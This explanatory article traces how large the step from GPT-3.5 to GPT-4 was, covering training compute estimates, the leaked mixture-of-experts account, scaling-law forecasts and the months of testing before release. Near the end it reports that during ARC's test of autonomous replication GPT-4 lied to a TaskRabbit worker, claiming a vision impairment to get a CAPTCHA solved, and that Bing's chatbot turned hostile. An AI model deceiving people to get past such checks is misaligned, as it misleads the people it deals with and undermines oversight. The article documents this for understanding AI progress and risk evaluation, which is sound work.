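# The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4: how large it was and why it looked sudden

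## What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were, and what counts as a jump

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written request, made by the American company OpenAI. GPT-3.5 is a family of models from 2022, including the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, which opened to the public on 30 November 2022. GPT-4 followed 104 days later, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) places GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth. Results like these made GPT-4 the standard example of one generation of AI models overtaking another.

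The gap looked narrower in some settings. In its announcement of GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough. OpenAI also had both models answer 5,214 prompts from real users and showed the answers to people who did not know which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 per cent of the prompts, which is a clear win but leaves many prompts on which the newer model brought no visible benefit. How large the step was, and whether it counts as a "jump", depends on the test, the version of GPT-3.5 and the trend used for comparison.

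### How a language model is made

The work has two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The average of these errors is the loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce the loss. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters.

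Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and the total number of operations in a training run is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Developers watch it closely because loss tends to fall as compute increases, roughly as a power law. They fit a formula of this kind, called a scaling law, to small models and extend it to large ones. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, citing competition and safety, so every figure for either is an outside estimate or a leak.

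Pre-training yields a base model, which mainly continues text. The training text contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and good and bad reasoning, so a base model may continue a question in many ways besides answering it. Post-training, the second stage, narrows the range of continuations. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores the quality of any reply, and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. It repeated this cycle several times.

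The effect of post-training on scores depends on the test. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model and the post-trained GPT-4 did equally well on average. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was much better after RLHF.

During both stages, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which people with access can test as separate models. The name "GPT-4" therefore refers to more than one model. OpenAI published some answers from an early GPT-4 beside those of the version it released. Given the same prompt about a dangerous chemical, the early version gave steps for making it and the released version refused.

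Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks in Python. Testers often use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question. The examples only indicate what kind of text should follow and don't change the model's parameters. OpenAI gave its models five examples for MMLU and none for HumanEval.

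These choices affect the score, so a comparison is fair only if both models were treated the same way, which was not always the case. For GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI lists chain-of-thought prompting (which leads the model to write out its intermediate steps) for GPT-4 but only plain five-shot prompting for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also included some of the benchmark's practice questions in GPT-4's training text. Some of the gain on that test may therefore come from these differences.

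### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened it to developers the following month. The next relevant models, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, came out on 15 March 2022, according to Analytics India Magazine. *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, presented them as new versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, so outsiders had no reason to think that a new generation had begun. On 28 November 2022 OpenAI added text-davinci-003, which outsiders again took for a GPT-3 model, as the title of Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* shows.

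ChatGPT followed two days later. OpenAI wrote that it had tuned the chatbot from "a model in the GPT‑3.5 series", which had finished training in early 2022. The chatbot that seemed new to the public in the winter of 2022 was therefore built on a model that was already many months old. In December, AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) treated GPT-3.5 as a previously unannounced update and repeated OpenAI's description of it as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI later wrote in its GPT-4 announcement that it had rebuilt its training software, designed a new supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud business Azure, and trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the system it would use for GPT-4.

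"GPT-3.5" thus covers at least code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI was selling to developers by the time GPT-4 came out. These models differ in their post-training. According to Scale, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, but trained text-davinci-003 with full reinforcement learning against a reward model. AIwire reported that ChatGPT was built on text-davinci-003, but OpenAI did not specify in its launch post which GPT-3.5 model it used.

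The choice of starting point changes both the elapsed time and the size of the gain. GPT-4 came one day short of a year after text-davinci-002 but 104 days after ChatGPT, so the same gain in ability looks three and a half times as fast when counted from ChatGPT. The gain itself also varies because OpenAI kept improving the GPT-3.5 models while they were available. OpenAI noted that these models had been producing fewer false statements "with continued iteration", and it compared GPT-4 with three successive versions of ChatGPT in its tests of factual accuracy. However, its main tables of exam and benchmark results label one column only "GPT-3.5", so readers can't be sure whether it refers to the ChatGPT of November 2022, text-davinci-002 or another version.

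### Three questions in one word

A lab can hold a model for months before anyone outside learns what it can do. OpenAI spent six months on post-training GPT-4, and before the release its staff were already using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. At any date there is therefore a public frontier, the best model that people outside the labs can use or read about, and an internal frontier, the best model any lab has, released or not. Calling GPT-4 a jump may mean that the public frontier moved much further than expected from its earlier pace, or that the internal frontier did. It may also mean that GPT-4 was better than expected from its additional training compute, regardless of when it appeared.

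An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the world has only one laboratory, and it trains four models, A to D.

| Model | Training ends | Release | Training compute (A = 1) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | month 12 | 1 | 30 |
| B | month 6 | month 18 | 3 | 40 |
| C | month 12 | never | 9 | 50 |
| D | month 18 | month 20 | 27 | 60 |

Every six months, the laboratory's staff finish a model that scores ten points higher than the one before, and each tripling of training compute adds ten points. The public gets A in month 12, B in month 18 and D in month 20, so it sees an improvement of ten points in six months and then twenty points in two months. Progress per month appears to have become six times as fast, although nothing unusual happened in the training of D. The Laboratory skipped the release of C and held D back for only two months, compared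 with twelve for A and B.

A model can be a jump relative to one trend but not the other. If a laboratory suddenly spends thirty times as much on compute for a training run as it ever has, the resulting model may fall exactly on the scaling law but arrive years ahead of the trend over time. A better training method can do the reverse, because it raises the score without added compute. If such methods appear at a steady rate, scores rise smoothly over time, but each method looks like a jump when scores are plotted against compute.

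### Sizing a discontinuity in years

To call a gain abrupt one needs a unit. The research project AI Impacts proposed one in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology that it extended until 2020. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

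discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention then raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between ten and 100 years, and large if it is 100 years or more. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

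Subtracting the elapsed years matters. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. In the invented series, the public trend before D ran at twenty points a year. D's twenty points equal one year of progress at that rate but arrived after two months, so D came ten months early. The laboratory had shortened its delay by the same ten months. If it had released D in month 30 instead, the public would have waited a year for the same twenty points and the discontinuity would have been zero, even though the release might still have felt startling.

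The number depends on several judgements, including where the earlier trend begins and what shape it has. AI Impacts usually assumes that the trend is linear or exponential. On that assumption, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years, but it shows none if the trend is hyperbolic. Establishing a trend also requires at least two earlier data points. When AI Impacts knows only that an advance came between two dates, it records the later one. If a laboratory keeps a model private, a rule like that will tend to measure the best public models.

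AI Impacts examined 38 trends that it had picked because they looked likely to contain discontinuities. In 20 of them it found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and it identified ten events that produced a large and robust discontinuity. Nuclear weapons were among the extreme cases, at about seven thousand years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. Of its two examples from AI, neither AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 was more than ten years ahead of its trend. But a ten-year threshold is coarse for AI, where GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3. AI Impacts would not count a system that arrived four years early, though such a system could still upset the plans of governments and companies.

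Forecasters care about the question because the answer affects planning. AI Impacts began its search to judge whether AI is likely to progress discontinuously on the way to human-level ability, and therefore which research and precautions are worth pursuing now. If capability arrives in large steps, people have fewer intermediate systems to learn from and less time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the ability itself. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes discontinuity from speed, since progress can be very fast and still continuous. In that case people can see it coming from the trend, even if they have little time to respond.

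Who has warning of a jump depends on its kind. When only the public frontier jumps, the laboratory has known for months, but regulators, competitors and users are surprised. Earlier disclosure would prevent that. When the internal frontier jumps because of a much larger training run, the laboratory can still predict the gain if its scaling law holds for the ability in question, and outsiders can too if they know how much compute the run uses. A gain well beyond that expected from the compute is the hardest to prepare for, because even the developers would discover it only by testing the checkpoints.

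## The training run: how much more compute, and what could be predicted

To judge whether GPT-4 was better than expected for its training compute, we need to know how much compute OpenAI used and what result that amount should have produced. OpenAI kept the amount secret, but outsiders' best guess is that GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5. OpenAI did publish two predictions of the result, one of the model's loss and one of its success on programming problems, with graphs showing how close they came.

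### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's technical report describes GPT-4 only in outline. The model is a Transformer, the neural-network design that most large language models share. OpenAI trained it on public data, such as text from the internet, and on data licensed from other companies. The company withheld the model's size, the training compute, the hardware, the training method, how it built the dataset and further details of the architecture.

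Kahn (2023) reports in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as the reason for the secrecy but expected safety to matter more once models could do more harm. Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Kahn that GPT-4 seemed to be more accurate partly because it was larger and trained on more data. So OpenAI's staff were willing to say that GPT-4 was larger and trained on more data, but not by how much.

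OpenAI was more open about the GPT-3.5 "test run" of its new training system, during which it found and fixed bugs and improved what it called its theoretical foundations. It described the GPT-4 run that followed as "unprecedentedly stable" by its own standards, and as its first large run whose performance it could predict accurately in advance. Stability matters because a run like this occupies thousands of chips for months. If the loss spikes or hardware fails, engineers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose the work done since.

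OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the system it later used for GPT-4, so the two models are a better matched pair than GPT-3 and GPT-4. But OpenAI repaired the system between the two runs, so some of GPT-4's advantage may come from the repairs rather than the added compute. OpenAI published nothing that would let a reader separate the two effects.

### Outside estimates of the compute

The main source for such estimates is Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two ways to calculate training compute when a developer has not published it. The first counts operations:

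training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of that top speed the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 per cent for large runs.

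The forecasting post *GPT-4 Predictions* takes a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 from Epoch's dataset. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the first formula then gives about 300 billion tokens of text. The figures for the two later models are less certain. The online database *Compute-intensive models* lists 2.58 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch AI gives the same figure for GPT-4 in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

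| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the model before | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | – | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.58 × 10²⁴ | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 | 67 |

On these figures, training compute grew by almost exactly the same factor from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This comparison uses multiples, as scaling laws do, rather than absolute differences.

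The ratios are uncertain because both later entries carry the grade "Speculative", the lowest of Epoch's three. Each grade is meant as a 90 per cent range. "Confident" figures should be right within a factor of three, "Likely" ones within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate because the figure is based on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. If both figures really could be off by a factor of 31, the ratio between them would be almost useless.

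The entry for GPT-4, however, has a much narrower range of its own, from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One reason for the difference may be that Epoch gives each model a single grade, which reflects whichever is least certain of its compute, parameters and dataset size. On the narrower range, GPT-4 used 26 to 140 times as much compute as GPT-3 and, if the GPT-3.5 figure is held fixed, three to 17 times as much as GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 figure adds considerable uncertainty of its own. Even that model's parameter count is a guess. The database gives 175 billion as a possibility, based partly on a paper that Microsoft researchers reportedly withdrew because they did not know the number.

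Google's PaLM gives the GPT-3.5 estimate a little support, because the estimate matches what a well-equipped competitor was doing at the time. Google published enough about PaLM's hardware for a "Confident" entry of 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it released the paper in April 2022, shortly after OpenAI's test run.

These totals cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* separates that figure from the compute a company uses for experiments, which can be large. The totals also do not depend on GPT-4's test scores, because Epoch estimated them from hardware and training duration. When Epoch lacks other evidence, it sometimes estimates a model's compute from its test scores. Using those estimates to check whether scores fit compute would be circular, and Epoch advises leaving them out of such analyses.

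### The leaked account

The most detailed description of GPT-4 is Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), an article for subscribers of the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They wrote that they had gathered the information from many sources, but OpenAI has not confirmed any of it. Readers soon copied the details to Twitter and Pastebin, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them.

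According to the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens of text and code at a cost of about $63 million. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that large parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts, only some of which process any given token. GPT-4 supposedly has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and uses two of them for each token.

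Patel and Wong attribute this choice to the cost of answering users. In an ordinary, "dense" model, the chips must load every parameter from memory for each token they generate. Patel and Wong calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, the speed they consider enough for even the fastest human readers. A mixture of experts lets a developer add parameters without using all of them for every token.

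The design also changes the estimate of training compute, since only the active parameters count. The two active experts have 222 billion parameters. Multiplying that by six and by 13 trillion tokens gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or somewhat more with the parts of the network that every token passes through. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

One can check this against the leaked hardware figures. The database entry lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI*, which repeats the leaked figures, gives the run's length as 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, so 25,000 of them could do at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ would be 33 per cent of that, a utilisation at the low end of the normal range. The price of $63 million also fits, as it comes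 to about $1.10 per chip per hour.

The agreement shows that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong, because whoever put the account together could have calculated some of them from the others, and Epoch's estimate relies on secondhand reports. An earlier rumour differs in its details. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters each. That gives nearly the same total, 1.76 trillion, but half as many experts as the leaked account. The model's rough scale is therefore more credible than any particular feature.

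### Why there was no model in between

OpenAI's announcement mentioned the test run and GPT-4, but no large model of intermediate size. OpenAI did not explain why, but the way such runs work suggests several possible reasons.

Before training a large model, a laboratory needs a large enough computer. Bass (2023) reported in *The insanely powerful supercomputer Microsoft built for AI workloads* that when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed to build it a supercomputer, Microsoft had nothing like what OpenAI needed and was not sure it could add such a large machine to its Azure cloud service without breaking the service. Microsoft has also described a strong push towards training larger models for longer, which required the machine to run reliably for long periods. Most of the expense and delay of building such a machine comes before the first training run and is the same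 whether the laboratory then uses the whole machine for one month or three.

A model halfway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in training compute, again counting in multiples, would have needed about 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the leaked figures are right, training it would have occupied the entire cluster for about 33 days and delayed GPT-4 by as long. OpenAI would then have had to post-train the model, which took six months for GPT-4, and it would have been out of date soon after its release.

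Money alone is a weaker explanation. Patel and Wong argue that even hundreds of millions of dollars per run are trivial for companies of this size. They think the real limit is time, because developers have to see results soon enough to change the design. However rich the company is, an intermediate run takes chips and time from the next big one.

A laboratory also can't get a good intermediate model simply by stopping a large run a third of the way through. It chooses the number of parameters at the start, and it usually plans the size of the adjustments to them for the whole run. The adjustments are large early on and very small at the end, and much of the final improvement comes with the small ones. A checkpoint from day 33 of a 95-day run is therefore usually worse than a model planned to finish on day 33. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that future training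 runs will last two to nine months.

Small training runs can serve many of the purposes of an intermediate model. OpenAI wrote that it could not extensively tune a model the size of GPT-4, since each attempt would have been a full run. Instead, it designed its methods to behave predictably at different sizes, tested them on small models and extrapolated. The small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute for one prediction and at most a ten-thousandth for the other. On the cluster described in the leak, a thousandth of the run would take a little over two hours and a ten-thousandth about 14 minutes.

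Epoch's estimates imply that all these test models used much less compute than GPT-3. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about a fifteenth of GPT-3's, and a ten-thousandth is about a 150th. OpenAI used the GPT-3.5 test run to find out whether the software and the machine would hold up in a long run at large scale, and did not need it as a point on the curve.

### Predicting the loss

OpenAI's first prediction concerned GPT-4's loss at the end of training. The company used this formula:

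L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute, measured so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, and L(C) is the loss that a model reaches with that compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. It exists because many sentences could continue in more than one way, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. The term aCᵇ is the rest of the loss, which shrinks as C grows because the exponent b is negative.

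OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured their loss on its own internal program code, a large body of text that was not in the training data. It then fitted a, b and c to the results and calculated the loss at C = 1. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from it. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

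OpenAI published the curve but not its constants, so the following example uses invented values of a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 2.00 | – |
| 0.000001 | 1.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.00001 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.0001 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 (extrapolated) | 1.20 | 0.30 over four tenfold steps |

The laboratory has measured the losses in the first four rows. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss, and each drop is about 79 per cent of the one before (the table rounds the figures). Continuing the series four more steps from the fourth row to GPT-4, with drops of 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05, gives a predicted loss of 1.20.

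The term c makes a large difference over such a distance. If the laboratory left it out and drew a pure power law through the third and fourth rows, it would predict a loss of 1.08. That curve would have only a slight error among the small models and would be far off only at the scale the laboratory wants to predict. Predicting across four orders of magnitude is therefore a fairly demanding test of the formula.

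The example also shows what a discontinuity relative to compute would look like. If the finished model had reached a loss of 1.10 instead of the predicted 1.20, it would have matched what this curve predicts for about a thousand times GPT-4's compute. Researchers would then have had good reason to say that something had changed in the largest run that could not be predicted from the smaller ones. OpenAI saw nothing like this, and GPT-4's final loss was close to the prediction for its compute.

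This is the best evidence against a sudden break during the scaling-up of GPT-4, but it has limits. OpenAI fitted the curve only to models it had trained with GPT-4's methods. If those methods were much better than GPT-3's, the whole curve would have moved down, small models included, and GPT-4 would still have landed on it. The fit therefore doesn't show how much of the progress since GPT-3 came from better methods. OpenAI also reported the result about its own model, on a private body of code, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

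A smooth loss curve can also hide large changes in what a model can do. With the invented constants, a model with an eighth of GPT-4's compute, roughly the estimate for GPT-3.5, has a loss of about 1.25, compared with 1.20 for GPT-4. This means that the smaller model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 29 per cent, and the larger one 30 per cent. It would be hard to guess from that difference that the larger model might pass an exam the smaller one fails. Real losses present the same difficulty, because the loss averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right.

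### Predicting the coding results

OpenAI therefore tried to predict something closer to an ability, the rate at which the model solves programming problems from HumanEval. It used a second law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that solve it. The left side of the equation is the average (E) of the logarithm of this rate over all the problems, with the sign changed so that it is positive and falls towards zero as the model improves. The constants α and k are both positive. The left side resembles the loss, which is also an average of negative logarithms of the probability of getting something right, and this may be why it follows a similar curve.

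With α = 0.3 and k = 0.2, which are again invented constants, the formula gives a typical pass rate of 5 per cent for a model with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, 15 per cent with a ten-thousandth, 30 per cent with a thousandth, and 74 per cent with the full amount. (These are geometric means, because the formula averages logarithms.) Someone who looked only at the first model might call the programming ability absent and later call its arrival sudden, although the pass rate rises smoothly with compute under this formula.

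The law is hard to apply to problems that small models rarely solve. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, the laboratory needs several hundred thousand attempts to measure the rate, and if the model never solves it, the logarithm of the rate is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results.

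OpenAI registered its predictions for these groups before GPT-4 had finished training, using only information from before the run. The models in the fit had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In its report, OpenAI shows the result for one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It states that the predictions for the other five were almost as good, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not explain this exception, but it noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

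The method worked, but only on the easier problems was it tested. A forecast would have been most informative for the 15 problems that OpenAI left out, because solving them would be evidence of a new ability. OpenAI suspected that the law holds for them too, but it could not check this with small models that never solve them. The registered predictions also do not include GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67 per cent, which covers the whole test.

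The predictions gave outsiders no warning, because OpenAI published them with the results on the day GPT-4 was released. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to register forecasts for various abilities before future large training runs, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI also reported a case in which extrapolation would have predicted the wrong trend. The case was Hindsight Neglect, a winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a decision by what was known when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out.

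A typical question describes a man who can play a game with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $10. On average he would lose $89 per game, but he plays and wins $10. The model is asked whether he made the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the bet was bad and he was lucky. Before the question, the model gets several solved examples in which good bets happen to win and bad bets happen to lose. It can therefore learn to judge a decision by either the odds or the outcome, and these two rules give different answers only on the last question.

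This plausibly explains why larger models did worse. A very weak model finds no rule and answers more or less at random. A better one picks up the pattern in the examples but applies the simpler rule of judging by the outcome, so it gets the final question wrong fairly consistently. A still better one can work out the odds. Accuracy would then fall at first and rise later, without any sudden change in how the models learn.

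OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and three smaller models, ada, babbage and curie. The downward trend across the earlier models reversed with GPT-4, and OpenAI noted that Wei and colleagues had recently found similar reversals on other tasks. A forecaster who had extended the trend from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

A single task is limited evidence, and the competition had selected this one because larger models did badly on it. A trend chosen for being strange is more likely than most to end. The comparison also covers only a handful of models, which differ in training as well as size. Still, it shows that an accurate forecast of the loss is not enough to predict each ability. OpenAI drew the same conclusion and described some abilities as still hard to predict.

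### From loss to test scores

*GPT-4 Predictions* estimated GPT-4's loss before the release, without inside knowledge. It started with a guess at the model's training compute, which OpenAI was keeping secret. It then used the scaling laws that the AI company DeepMind had published with its model Chinchilla to calculate the best number of parameters and tokens for that much compute, and from those the expected loss. Predicting GPT-4's abilities would still have required a way to turn that loss into exam results.

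That final conversion has remained difficult, especially for multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30 per cent. If it gives the three wrong ones 25, 25 and 20 per cent, it picks the correct option and scores a point. If it gives them 40, 20 and 10 per cent, it picks a wrong one and scores nothing. The correct option has the same probability in both cases, so predicting that probability is not enough to predict the score. A forecast must also include how the remaining 70 per cent is divided among the wrong options, which can change separately with scale.

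Programming tasks avoid this particular problem because they have no fixed list of wrong answers. They are one kind of generative test, in which the model has to write out its solution. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) looks for laws for such tests, the same kind of prediction OpenAI attempted with HumanEval.

Epoch's work from 2025 gives some idea of how closely benchmark scores track compute. According to its documentation, scores are predictable when a developer scales up one family of models, as with GPT-4's coding results, and less predictable across families that differ in design, data or training. To measure the second case, Epoch fitted S-shaped curves to the benchmark scores of models whose compute it knew, held some models out, and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with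 a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, the estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times the true figure.

With an error of 2.2, the method can detect an eightfold increase in compute, the estimated gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not a modest break from the trend. Epoch had already narrowed the task by fitting only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering, so models with the same amount of training may score quite differently.

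## The seven months between the end of training and release

GPT-4's training run ended in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, published at the release, gives the August date. It says GPT-4 "finished training" then, which evidently means pre-training, because OpenAI kept post-training the model for months afterwards. The release came on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August.

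If the model of August 2022 could already do most of what the public saw in March 2023, OpenAI had made the advance by that summer and the public learned of it about seven months late. The delay was shorter if post-training supplied much of the ability, because OpenAI would then have made the advance later.

### Outside testers and two versions of the model

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for flaws in the model, a practice known as red teaming. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. In each round, the experts tested a version of the model and OpenAI then changed it. The company conceded that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks.

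OpenAI compares two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had few safety measures. GPT-4-launch had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI left out the base model because experts had trouble getting it to show the behaviour they wanted to study.

GPT-4-early could already do fairly complicated work. One tester connected it to a literature search, a database of molecules, and tools for planning chemical syntheses and checking what suppliers sell. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model used these tools to find similar compounds that the tester could buy.

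The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself, and wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. The versions ARC tested could not. In one exercise, though, the model asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and told him it had a vision impairment.

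OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4, without permission to fine-tune them, but never the version released to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI's own staff tested GPT-4-launch for flaws on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

### Gates, Microsoft and Bing

Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates wrote in March 2023 that he had challenged OpenAI in mid-2022 to build a system that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without special training for it. American school pupils take the exam to earn university credit. Gates expected the challenge to take two or three years. In September 2022 OpenAI showed him its model answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave its answers the top mark. If Gates remembered the month correctly, the model did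 this within about two months of the end of pre-training.

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft also had access that autumn. They tested an early, text-only version and published their findings in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. They admitted that their approach was informal. It relied largely on examples they had chosen themselves, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version.

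"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes three attempts by GPT-4, over about a month, to write code that draws a unicorn. The drawing improved each time. Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, later said in a talk that the drawings got worse again once OpenAI began to train the model for safety. A single prompt is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model's abilities were still changing during post-training that autumn, and not always for the better.

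The wider public first used GPT-4 without knowing it. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft introduced a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and said only that it ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4. By then, people at the front of Bing's waiting list had been using a version of it for up to 35 days. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes became hostile or declared its love for the user, and within ten days of the launch Microsoft limited the number of messages per conversation.

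Some people may have used GPT-4 even earlier. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version in Bing in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, the company's independent board members learned of the missing approval from an employee, not from Altman.

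### Six months or eight

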